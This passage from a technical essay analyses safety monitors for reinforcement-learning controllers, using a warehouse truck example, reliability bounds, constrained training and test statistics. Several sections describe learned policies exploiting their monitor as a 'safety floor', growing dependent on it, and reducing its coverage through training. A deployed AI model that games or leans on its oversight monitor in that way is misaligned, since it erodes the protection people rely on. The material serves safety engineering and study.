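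Littlewood and Povyakalo give a simpler rule for confidence levels: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But a fault tree needs an average failure probability, and the rule doesn't limit how high the probability could be in the remaining 15%.

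### Quasi-perfect monitors

Testing does surprisingly little to support a claim of perfection. A monitor that passes a million tests may be perfect, or it may have a flaw that appears once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues therefore define a *quasi-perfect* channel as one whose failure probability is below some very small number ε. If pB now means the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

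P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

They choose ε so that a quasi-perfect channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. In their example, a reactor faces two demands a year for 50 years, and ε has to be about 10⁻⁴ for a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands. The truck fleet would face about 2,000 dangerous moves in ten years, so the same standard gives an ε of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' numerical examples, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessors begin with strong confidence in the channel. Raising the number of failure-free tests from 100,000 to ten million leaves the upper limit on the probability of imperfection at 2.8%, but lowers the limit on the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect from 2.5% to about one in a million. With only 1,000 tests, the original method gives a slightly better limit for the whole system. They acknowledge that the gain is modest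 for realistic numbers of tests.

Quasi-perfection also gives up an advantage of perfection, because a monitor that is quasi-perfect for today's policy may not be for a retrained one.

A reviewer of their paper doubted that assessors who would not describe their beliefs in full would be more willing to state a few percentages, given the legal consequences of a mistake. Zhao and colleagues reply that stating a few percentages is still much easier, and that an assessor who can't do even that should refuse to make the claim. Refusing is honest, but it leaves the warehouse without a figure to use. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes the operating records of earlier, similar systems as a better source of evidence.

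### What happens when the monitor catches something

The most substantial criticism comes from Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*. Popov records each channel's failures separately, instead of recording only whether the whole system failed. He confirms that the pessimistic assumptions stay pessimistic as long as neither channel fails, but they may produce optimistic predictions after a channel failure. In one case, failures of channel A lead to the conclusion that the system is certainly perfect.

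That absurd result follows from step 2 of the proof, which assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Under this assumption, if A fails and B handles the demand, B must be perfect. The assumption is safe for calculating a limit before the system enters service, but it is badly wrong about how a flawed monitor behaves.

Popov also finds that treating the system as a single unit can give a more optimistic prediction than tracking the channels separately, even when no failures have occurred. Making each assumption pessimistic does not guarantee a pessimistic prediction once assessors update their beliefs.

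The problem matters more for the truck than for a reactor, because the fleet's monitors should catch about 200 dangerous moves a year. If the engineers updated PB1 under the assumption in step 2, the first successful stop would reduce it to zero. The formula would then place no limit on the policy's failure rate as long as M1 stayed within the share. The engineers should keep PB1 at the value they can justify from the monitor's design and analysis, and use the record of successful stops to estimate how often the policy makes dangerous moves.

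## Training the controller within its share

The truck's policy is allowed up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour if the protective stop misses one in 1,000 of them. Engineers can train a policy to stay within this limit with constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the expected total cost within a set budget. They first have to decide which event counts as a cost.

### Counting collisions or counting dangerous moves

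The cost could apply only to harmful collisions that happen with the stop running, or to every dangerous move, whether or not the stop catches it. For an episode of H hours, so that an eight-hour shift gets eight times the hourly budget, the two constraints are

E[harmful collisions] ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷ × H

E[dangerous moves] ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁴ × H.

If the miss probability were 10⁻³ for every policy, both constraints would allow the same policies. They would still work very differently in training, because dangerous moves would be 1,000 times as frequent as the collisions they lead to.

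Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 copies of the truck at ten times real speed, which gives 240,000 truck-hours a day. A policy exactly at its limit makes about 120 dangerous moves a day but causes a harmful collision only once every eight days. A common way to enforce the limit, the Lagrangian method, puts a price λ on each unit of cost and trains the policy on its reward minus λ times its cost. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the price:

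λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d)),

where C is the measured cost, d is the budget and η sets the size of the adjustment. With 120 events a day, the price can settle. If only collisions count, nearly every batch contains none, so the price drifts down and the policy takes more risks until a collision pushes the price up again. The signal is plentiful early in training, when the policy drives badly, and fades as the policy approaches its limit.

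A collision count also depends on how well the simulator reproduces the scanner. If the simulator leaves out dust on the scanner and people's dark clothing, and its scanner misses only one dangerous move in 10,000, a policy can make 5 × 10⁻³ dangerous moves per hour and still meet the collision budget. In the warehouse, where the stop misses one in 1,000, that policy causes 5 × 10⁻⁶ harmful collisions per hour, ten times the branch's share. If the simulated scanner never misses, the collision count is always zero and the budget doesn't restrain the policy.

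A policy will usually take as much risk as the budget allows, because driving faster and closer to people moves more pallets. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) warns that large safety budgets can make an agent less conservative and, if large enough, lead to crashes. Some of its experiments used a budget of only 10⁻⁷ per episode.

Counting every dangerous move avoids depending on the simulated scanner, but requires a way to recognise those moves. Whenever the scanner triggers, the simulator can copy the scene and run the copy with the stop disabled to see whether anyone gets hurt. Counting the scanner's interventions instead would be easier but misleading. The truck's budget allows 0.01 false trips per hour, 20 times the allowance for dangerous moves, so most interventions would be false trips. The count would also omit any dangerous moves the scanner missed.

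### Weighting each move by its chance of causing harm

A plain count of dangerous moves treats them all alike. For example, a policy might make 3 × 10⁻⁴ ordinary dangerous moves per hour, of which the stop misses one in 1,000, and also take 10⁻⁵ corners per hour so fast that a pallet slides off and hits someone. The total of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour is well within the allowance. But without the speed interlock, nothing prevents the pallet collisions, so the policy causes about 10⁻⁵ harmful collisions per hour, 20 times the branch's share.

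The engineers can prevent this by setting the cost of each move to its miss probability, such as 0.001 for an ordinary dangerous move and 1 for a sliding pallet. The expected cost then equals the expected harm, so the budget is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as for the collision count. Ordinary dangerous moves still provide a frequent signal. A policy that makes 3 × 10⁻⁴ of them per hour uses 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget, so it can let a pallet slide at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

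The weights have to come from tests of the real stop, and an error in a weight changes the allowance just as an error in the overall miss probability does. The signal for sliding pallets would also be as rare as the one for collisions, so an interlock handles them better than training.

### What a limit on expected cost leaves uncontrolled

The budget limits the average rate of dangerous moves, so a policy can meet it and still be very dangerous in a few situations. Suppose the warehouse does its stocktaking on 1% of shifts, when the aisles are full of people. A policy that makes 0.05 dangerous moves per hour on those shifts and none on the others averages exactly 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. With a miss probability of 10⁻³, it causes 5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful collisions per hour during stocktaking, 50 times the target for the whole truck. A separate budget for stocktaking shifts would prevent this, but only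 if somebody anticipated stocktaking and simulated enough of it.

The budget can also undercount delayed harm. Reinforcement learning algorithms often discount future events, so harm counts for less the later it happens. If the algorithm discounts harm by 1% per step and the truck's controller takes ten steps a second, harm that occurs a minute later counts for about 0.24% of its full value. A policy that picks up pallets carelessly would then receive almost no penalty for the ones that fall off in the next aisle.

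The limit also covers only the policy that training is meant to produce, not the policies the algorithm tries along the way. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that Lagrangian methods do not prevent violations during training and may need them to learn. Violations are acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse with people in it, where the stop has to be on from the first hour of training.

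### Training with the stop switched on

Even in simulation, training with the stop on helps because the policy learns in the conditions it will later work in and wastes less time on situations that are already hopeless. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross terrain with lava on it. Some had a *shield*, a monitor that removed risky actions before the agent chose. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely touched the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it broke the safety rule throughout training.

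A policy trained without its monitor may also work badly with it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a small drone to follow a path without a *safety filter*, a monitor that changes an unsafe command as little as necessary to make it safe. When they added the filter afterwards, the drone tracked the path poorly. Such a controller can start *chattering*, in which it repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects them. On the truck, chattering would mean a series of emergency stops in front of the same person, each with a chance of a miss.

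However, the stop removes information the policy needs. Suppose a filter limits the truck to 1 metre per second near a person. Whether the policy proposes 1.1 metres per second or 3, the truck travels at 1 and the reward is the same, so training does not favour the milder mistake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They prove that a perfectly accurate estimate of future reward would be flat across all the unsafe actions that the filter turns into the same safe one, so the policy would have no gradient to follow among them. A plain stop has a similar effect, because slightly dangerous and very dangerous moves both end with the truck standing still.

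Interventions also change which situations the policy encounters in training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a shielded agent never visits some states, which can make it too conservative. For the truck, the more serious problem is that the policy isn't trained for the cases the stop misses. If the simulated stop always halts the truck a metre from a person, the policy gets no training at closer distances, yet it will be in control at half a metre when the real scanner misses someone. The survey suggests using a shield early in training and lifting it gradually as the agent learns the constraints.

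Training data can hide dangerous actions that the controller proposed. Some methods record the action the machine carried out instead of the one the controller proposed. If engineers keep only that record, a dangerous proposal that a safety monitor replaced looks harmless, and they cannot count it against the controller's share of the risk target.

### Whether reliance on the monitor matters

Researchers disagree about whether a policy should learn to operate without its monitor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can still reach the best performance that the safety constraints allow. *FAITH* (2026), which trains controllers for systems with many moving parts, follows this approach and gives the task policy no safety term in its reward, so safety affects the policy only through what the filter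 does to its actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may grow dependent on its filter, but consider this no problem if the filter stays on.

That is true of a filter that never fails. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots to compete against each other, approximates the perfect filter in its theory with a learned one. If a policy relied on a learned filter once an hour and the filter failed one time in 1,000, there would be 10⁻³ failures per hour, 2,000 times the truck's share.

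*Turning Safety into Competence* argues that a policy trained with its filter learns to avoid unnecessary overrides because they interfere with the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows a similar effect in a drifting car, whose filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer later. But a policy has no such reason to avoid overrides that lose less time than the risky driving saves. Suppose the truck saves one second per corner by cutting corners closely, and one corner in 1,000 leads to an emergency stop that takes 20 seconds. Over 1,000 corners, the policy gains a net 980 seconds. At 30 corners an hour, it makes 0.03 dangerous moves per hour, 60 times its allowance. The penalty λ would have to exceed 980 seconds per dangerous move to make careful cornering the better choice.

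*Learning When to Act* (2026) may contain an example of such a bargain. Its policies choose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one, and they are rewarded more for waiting longer. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average wait was 0.308 seconds with a run-time monitor and a penalty for triggering it. Without them, it was 0.167 seconds, and the cart and pole strayed about twice as far from where they should be. The paper describes the monitor as a safety floor that the policy can exploit. Since the experiment removed the monitor and the penalty together, it can't show how much each contributed. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps on a pendulum task, so the learned policy had little control over the pendulum.

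### Switching the monitor off after training

The most direct test of whether a controller relies on its monitor is to train it with the monitor and then remove it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) trained 880 agents in simulation, using ten random starting points for each set-up, and tested each finished policy 100 times with the monitor on and off. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions without approaching too fast. Some agents received a small penalty whenever the monitor intervened. The table shows success rates for one learning algorithm with a monitor that took over only when its backup controller was about to lose the ability to recover.

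| Task | Penalty per intervention | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The two-dimensional docking policies trained without a penalty performed excellently with the monitor but worse once it was removed. Training with a penalty reduced this dependence on the monitor but did not eliminate it. In three dimensions, the policies trained with a penalty performed equally well with or without the monitor. Dependence also varied between agents that differed only in their random starting point, so a warehouse that trained its policy twice could get one that relied on the stop and one that did not.

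The penalty was 0.001 for each step on which the monitor intervened, and the reward for docking was 1, so 100 steps of intervention would cancel only a tenth of that reward. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalty sizes. Overall, they got the best policies by training without a monitor and penalising actual violations of the safety limits. If the agent has to stay safe during training, they recommend using the monitor and penalising its interventions.

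Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about claims in this field. When they tried to replicate earlier studies, they found comparisons that favoured the safe method, for instance by giving it easier starting positions. When they corrected for this bias, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

### How large the penalty should be

Markgraf and colleagues tested several penalties on four simulated tasks. Their penalty grows with the square of the correction, w × (proposed action − safe action)², so large mistakes are again penalised more than small ones. With w = 1, the penalty would be 0.01 for the truck that proposed 1.1 metres per second and 4 for the one that proposed 3. The table shows the average number of interventions per test run for some of their results. A return closer to zero is better.

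| Task | Weight w | Interventions without penalty | Interventions with penalty | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.1 | 170 | 1 | −177 | −33 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 170 | 51 | −177 | −114 |
| Quadrotor | 2 | 194 | 46 | −49 | −43 |
| Building energy | 1 | 17 | 0 | −16 | −23 |
| Navigation | 2 | 84 | 97 | −34 | −48 |

(The pendulum rows come from a different learning algorithm than the others.)

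The penalty improved both safety and performance on the pendulum and the quadrotor, a small flying vehicle. Both tasks reward staying near a balanced position, which is also safe. In the building, where the policy controlled a battery and a heat pump, the penalty ended the interventions but raised the combined cost of electricity and discomfort. On the navigation task, it made both safety and performance worse, and even the best weight only reduced interventions from 84 to 80. An obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the best route ran along the edge of the unsafe area.

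The warehouse truck is much more like the navigation task than a pendulum, since its shortest route also passes close to people and shelves. On the navigation task, a different method did better by treating the filter as part of the policy and training the policy directly on the size of each correction. This cut interventions from 82 to between 40 and 44, but took about three and a half times as long to compute as the simplest method.

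None of these experiments achieves a rate close to the truck's allowance of one dangerous move in 2,000 hours. Their filters intervene many times in a single run, and Markgraf and colleagues assume that every intervention works. The results are useful for choosing a training method but not for predicting how often the trained controller will make a dangerous move.

Penalising interventions has another weakness, which these experiments could not reveal because their filter never failed. The penalty applies only to moves that the monitor catches. At its allowance, the truck's policy makes 1,000 dangerous moves in two million hours, of which the stop catches 999 and misses one. If training removes 90% of the moves that the stop catches and none of those it misses, about 101 remain. The policy then makes about a tenth as many dangerous moves, but the miss probability has risen from 0.1% to about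 1%, so the truck causes as many harmful collisions as before. An engineer who multiplied the new rate of dangerous moves by the old miss probability would calculate a tenth as many collisions.

### A driving policy at five stages of training

Coverage can fall even when training does not penalise interventions. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a better controller could make an unchanged monitor less effective. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car through a town, controlling it directly from the car's sensor data, and saved the network at five stages of training.

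The monitor contained no machine learning. It used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and compared two successive scans to estimate how fast an obstacle was approaching. If the car was too close to brake in time at that speed, the monitor applied the brakes.

Each stage used the same 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

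Terrosi and colleagues first ran every trip without the monitor and recorded the policy's actions. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before a recorded crash. If they had repeated the trips with the monitor fully active, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation. The replay shows whether the monitor would have prevented each recorded crash, which is needed to measure coverage.

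| Stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

In default traffic, the policy's own crash rate fell by 42% from stage 2 to stage 5, but the car with its monitor became no safer. In heavier traffic, it became clearly more dangerous.

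| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 to 5 | Coverage, stage 2 to 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 to 0.29 | 0.76 to 0.57 | 0.120 to 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 to 0.32 | 0.73 to 0.54 | 0.130 to 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 to 0.51 | 0.75 to 0.60 | 0.173 to 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 to 0.55 | 0.74 to 0.60 | 0.192 to 0.220 |

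At every level, stage 5 was the safest policy without the monitor, but stage 2 was the safest with it. Averaged over the four levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 per km at stage 2 to 0.174 at stage 5. An engineer who assumed that coverage measured at stage 2 still applied at stage 5 would have predicted a fall to 0.107, 39% below the true rate.

### Which crashes the extra training removed

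In default traffic, training from stage 2 to stage 5 more than halved the rate of crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, but did not reduce the rate of crashes it missed. The stage 2 policy would have crashed 0.50 times per km without the monitor, which prevented 0.38 crashes per km and missed 0.12. At stage 5, the monitor prevented about 0.165 per km and missed 0.125.

The difficulty model explains most of this. In the earlier example, where the same 1% of scenes are hard for both the policy and the monitor, suppose training cuts the policy's failure rate on ordinary scenes from 1% to 0.01% and changes nothing else. The policy then fails a tenth as often overall, but joint failures fall by only about 1%, and the miss probability rises from 0.93% to 9.1%.

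Neither the model nor the study shows why the car became more dangerous in heavier traffic. With the monitor and scenes unchanged, joint failures can rise only if the policy gets worse in some situations that the monitor handles badly. One possible cause is speed, since a faster car needs more room to stop. A training loss weighted by the monitor's miss probability would have penalised worse driving in those situations, whereas a plain count of dangerous moves would have shown only the overall improvement.

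### How far the driving study carries

The policies in the study were very immature. Without its monitor, even the best one crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic, far too often for any carmaker to put it on a road. Terrosi and colleagues accepted this because frequent crashes gave them enough events to count. They offer the study as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

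All five stages also come from one training run, and another run might have shown a smaller effect or none. Some of the differences are small, and the rise from 0.120 to 0.125 in default traffic could easily be chance, since each traffic level had only 600 scenarios and each trip could contain at most one crash. The fall in coverage is much better supported because it is large and appears at all four traffic levels.

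The design also prevented the monitor from causing harm, because its false alarms did not trigger the brakes. The monitor raised false alarms in roughly 0.4% to 1% of the situations in which the car was safe. At ten simulation steps a second, a false alarm on 0.5% of steps would mean 180 an hour. A monitor that had to avoid most of these alarms would probably have lower coverage than the study reports. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a better controller could even cause more harmful interventions, by learning bold manoeuvres that it would have completed safely without them.

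They propose repeating the experiment with better-trained policies and several training runs, and testing whether using the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further. No such replication seems to have been published. The test of training with alerts would be especially valuable because research on safety filters most often recommends a penalty for each intervention as the remedy.

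In the driving study, coverage had to fall by many percentage points to cancel the improvement. A much smaller fall would be enough for a truck whose stop rarely misses. If training halves the rate of dangerous moves, the truck becomes safer only if the miss probability less than doubles. A fall in coverage from 99.9% to 99.8% would double the miss probability and cancel the halving, and a test that placed a few hundred obstacles in front of the scanner would be very unlikely to detect that fall.

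The engineers can allow for this when they choose which version of the policy to install. Teams usually save a policy many times during training and keep the version with the best reward or the fewest dangerous moves. In the driving study, a team following that rule would have selected stage 5, while a team comparing crash rates with the monitor running would have selected stage 2. The truck's harmful collisions are too rare to compare directly, so its engineers would have to replay each candidate's dangerous moves against the stop and compare the weighted totals.

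## What evidence shows that the allocation holds

On paper, the truck's branch meets its share if the policy makes at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour and the stop misses at most one in 1,000 of them. Engineers need test results to show that real trucks do this, and the simplest kind is a long run in which nothing goes wrong. If events arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which is about 5% when λt is 3. A run of t hours without an event therefore supports a rate below about

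3 / t

at 95% confidence. A truck at or above that rate would pass such a test at most 5% of the time.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule in ISO 21448. The standard's example uses the rule to set how far testers must drive to check that an automatic emergency brake rarely activates for no reason.

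For the policy's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, the rule requires 6,000 hours without a dangerous move. A fleet of 100 trucks, each working 5,000 hours a year, would log that many hours in four or five days. For the whole branch, with a share of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rule requires six million hours without a harmful collision, which would take the fleet 12 years.

The test also rejects many good policies. A policy that makes dangerous moves at half the permitted rate would pass 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the rate would pass 74% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues warn that a team must not extend the test after a failure. If the engineers responded to one dangerous move by extending the run to about 9,500 hours, the length required by a plan that allowed one event from the start, a policy exactly at its limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

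A test can allow some failures if the team plans for them. In the stop-sign example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, the recogniser passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. A recogniser exactly at the target failure rate of 0.002 would miss about 200, but the limit is lower because the example requires 99.99% confidence that the target is met. If a quarter of the target is reserved for use outside the intended scope, the limit drops to about 105.

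### Where the saving comes from

Testing the policy alone takes a thousandth of the time needed to test the branch, because the stop is credited with reducing risk by a factor of 1,000. That credit needs its own evidence. By the same rule, showing a miss probability of 10⁻³ requires 3,000 demands on the stop without a miss.

| Claim | Test without an event | Time for the fleet of 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
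| At most 0.01 false trips per hour | 300 hours | 5 hours |
| At most 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour | 6,000 hours | 4 days |
| At most 2 × 10⁻⁶ scanner breakdowns per hour | 1.5 million hours | 3 years |
| At most one miss in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 12 years |
| At most 5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful collisions per hour | 6 million hours | 12 years |

The last two rows match because a policy at its limit takes six million hours to produce 3,000 dangerous moves. In general, waiting for 3/m demands that arrive at a rate r takes 3/(r × m) hours, which is also the time needed to test the branch directly. Improving the policy doesn't shorten the wait. If it made only 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour, the stop could miss one in 200 and testing it would need only 600 demands, but they would still take six million hours to arrive.

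All of the saving therefore comes from staging demands instead of waiting for them. At five minutes each, a crew could stage 3,000 in 250 hours. But pushing the same dummy into the same aisle 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000, as with Pai's twelve images of one sign. The staged demands also have to resemble the ones the policy creates. Suppose the dependent fraction is 1%. A fair sample of 3,000 demands would then contain about 30 moves with a shared cause. If the crew stages none of them, the stop could pass all 3,000 tests with a true miss probability of 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

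The policy itself is a better source. A policy at its limit would produce 3,000 dangerous moves in 25 days in the training simulator, and the crew could then reproduce those scenes in front of a real scanner. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator matches the real world. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) emphasises that simulated results are only as trustworthy as that match. The match can fail for a new policy even if it was good for the old one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a new driving policy that occasionally does something strange and confuses human drivers. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old policy never caused any.

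Recordings from earlier products have a similar weakness. Betschinske and colleagues report that a team can use them to estimate how often a brake's decision logic turns a false collision warning into an unnecessary stop. But the team then has to show that the recordings trigger warnings the same way new driving would, and Betschinske and colleagues leave how to show this to future research.

Staged demands also provide little evidence of how often a scanner breaks down. A scanner that works throughout a 250-hour trial may still break down too often in service, so the evidence for that row of the table has to come from many scanners used over a long time, usually through the supplier's records.

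### Multiplying two confidence limits

Suppose the tests give the engineers 95% confidence that the policy's rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 10⁻³. Without further assumptions, these results guarantee only 90% confidence that the product is below 5 × 10⁻⁷, because each method gives a limit that is too low up to 5% of the time, and either error can make the product of the limits too low. Betschinske and colleagues quote the general rule from ISO 21448 that the combined confidence is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂), where α₁ and α₂ are the accepted chances of error in the two tests. To guarantee 95%, the engineers could test each part to 97.5% confidence, which takes about 7,400 hours and 3,700 demands.

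For two separate tests with no failures, this correction is very cautious. A truck with both parts exactly at their limits would pass both tests only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If one part were better than its limit and the other correspondingly worse, the truck would be even less likely to pass. But this calculation assumes that both tests sample real operation fairly and that their errors are independent. If both rely on a simulator that leaves out people in dark clothing, both limits can be wrong for the same reason, and a higher confidence level in each test would not correct them.

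### The limits of testing

Some targets are too strict for any test of the whole system. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) cites two earlier papers on this problem, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini. As the required failure probability falls, testing becomes very expensive and then infeasible. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

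If assessors begin with no preference among the possible failure rates, the probability of another s hours without a failure after t hours without one is t / (t + s). After 6,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 6,000 is therefore only 50%.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye apply the argument about the limits of testing to self-driving cars. They estimate that human drivers have 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per hour and argue that society will expect a machine to be 1,000 times safer, which gives a target rate λ of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They say that testing this at 30 miles per hour would take more than 30 billion miles, and that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again. Driving 30 billion miles at that speed takes 1/λ hours. A car that exactly met the target would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident,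 so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below the target requires about 90 billion miles without one.

Labelling the images adds another cost. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate that a direct test of a car's perception would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them at German wages would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The estimate relies on several rough assumptions about how safe the car should be, but the cost is so high that correcting these assumptions would hardly make the test affordable.

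### Validating redundant sensors separately

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose avoiding most of this testing with redundant sensing. At least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, so that a dangerous sensing error requires more than one to fail. They say that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would then be enough to test against a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If two subsystems fail independently, and the system fails only when both fail in the same hour, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows each subsystem a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the square root of the target. Showing this for one subsystem takes about 95,000 hours of recordings, and the same recordings can serve for both. This calculation treats each hour as one trial. With one-second trials, the same target would allow each subsystem about 1.9 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, and 1,600 hours would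 be enough. Using an hour is more cautious, but neither figure is much use unless the failures are independent.

ISO 21448 describes the same kind of saving in an annex. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a team may set a separate test target for each redundant channel, but it must analyse whether the channels are independent and include any dependence in its statistical model.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate what happens without independence. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

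P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p².

If p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the correlation is only 0.01, the first term is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 320 times the target. The correlation must be about as small as p to keep the joint probability within twice the target.

Someone therefore has to show that the correlation is that small, and Gottschalk and colleagues find that this takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Their derivation is slightly loose because it uses an approximation better suited to ordinary measurements than to rare yes-or-no events, and it combines a two-sided formula with one-sided values. A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Two independent subsystems at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would fail together once in a billion hours, so ruling out a higher joint rate takes about three billion hours without a joint failure.

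They also found a correlation of 0.71 between pairs of small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten letters from the same images. Using separate training images reduced it to about 0.58, while changing the network's design or starting values made almost no difference. These networks misread about one letter in ten. At a correlation of 0.58, when one network was wrong, the other was wrong about 62% of the time. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

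These experiments are weak evidence about a camera and a radar on a car, because the networks were simple, their error rates were high, and the different "sensors" were different views of the same three-dimensional digits. Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary, but their statistical objection doesn't depend on the experiments. Separate tests can show that each subsystem is good enough by itself. To argue that the subsystems fail independently, engineers have to use the physics of the sensors and a search for shared causes, and they should limit how much credit they take for independence.

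The proposal also covers only sensing. For driving decisions, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on formal rules about safe distances and right of way. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) suggests that these decisions strongly affect safety. In its model, accident risk depended mainly on the failure rate of the driving policy and its safety monitors, because the perception system usually detected the hazard correctly but the policy could still mishandle it.

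The allocation is easier to check for the warehouse than for the carmaker because the truck's policy is allowed a dangerous move every 2,000 hours. A simulator can therefore produce thousands of these moves, and the engineers can test the scanner on exactly those scenes. This measures the scanner's miss probability directly, including any dependence that the simulator reproduces.

### Starting from what assessors already believe

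Bayesian methods combine test results with a *prior*, which is how likely the assessors consider each possible failure rate before the test. The result is a probability distribution for the failure rate, which engineers can use in a fault tree.

Littlewood and colleagues apply this to two redundant channels. A tester who treats the system as a black box records only system failures, while one who records each channel separately sees whether both channels, only A, only B, or neither failed on each demand. In their worked case, channel A fails on one demand in 1,000 and channel B on one in 2,000, and both figures are known from long use. The assessors consider every joint failure probability from zero to 5 × 10⁻⁴ equally likely, then run 10,000 demands.

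| Result of 10,000 demands | Limit with 95% probability, system failures only | Limit with 95% probability, channels recorded separately |
|---|---|---|
| A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times, never together | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times, once together | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Neither channel fails | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Recording the channels separately helps when they fail at different times. The first row shows no joint failures, as we would expect from independent channels, which would produce only 0.005 joint failures in 10,000 demands at these failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues interpret this row as a sign of negative correlation because they would have expected 2.5 joint failures even from independent channels, but that expectation comes from their prior. The result is evidence against the strong positive correlation assumed in that prior.

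In the last row, a perfect test leaves the assessors less confident than they were at the start, when their limit was 4.75 × 10⁻⁴. This happens because they are assumed to know both channels' failure rates exactly. If A and B must fail at fixed rates, the best explanation for a run with so few failures is that the failures overlap. Littlewood and colleagues recognise this defect in the simplification. They also show that the separate records add nothing under a Dirichlet prior, a common and convenient choice, because it always gives the same answer as recording only system failures.

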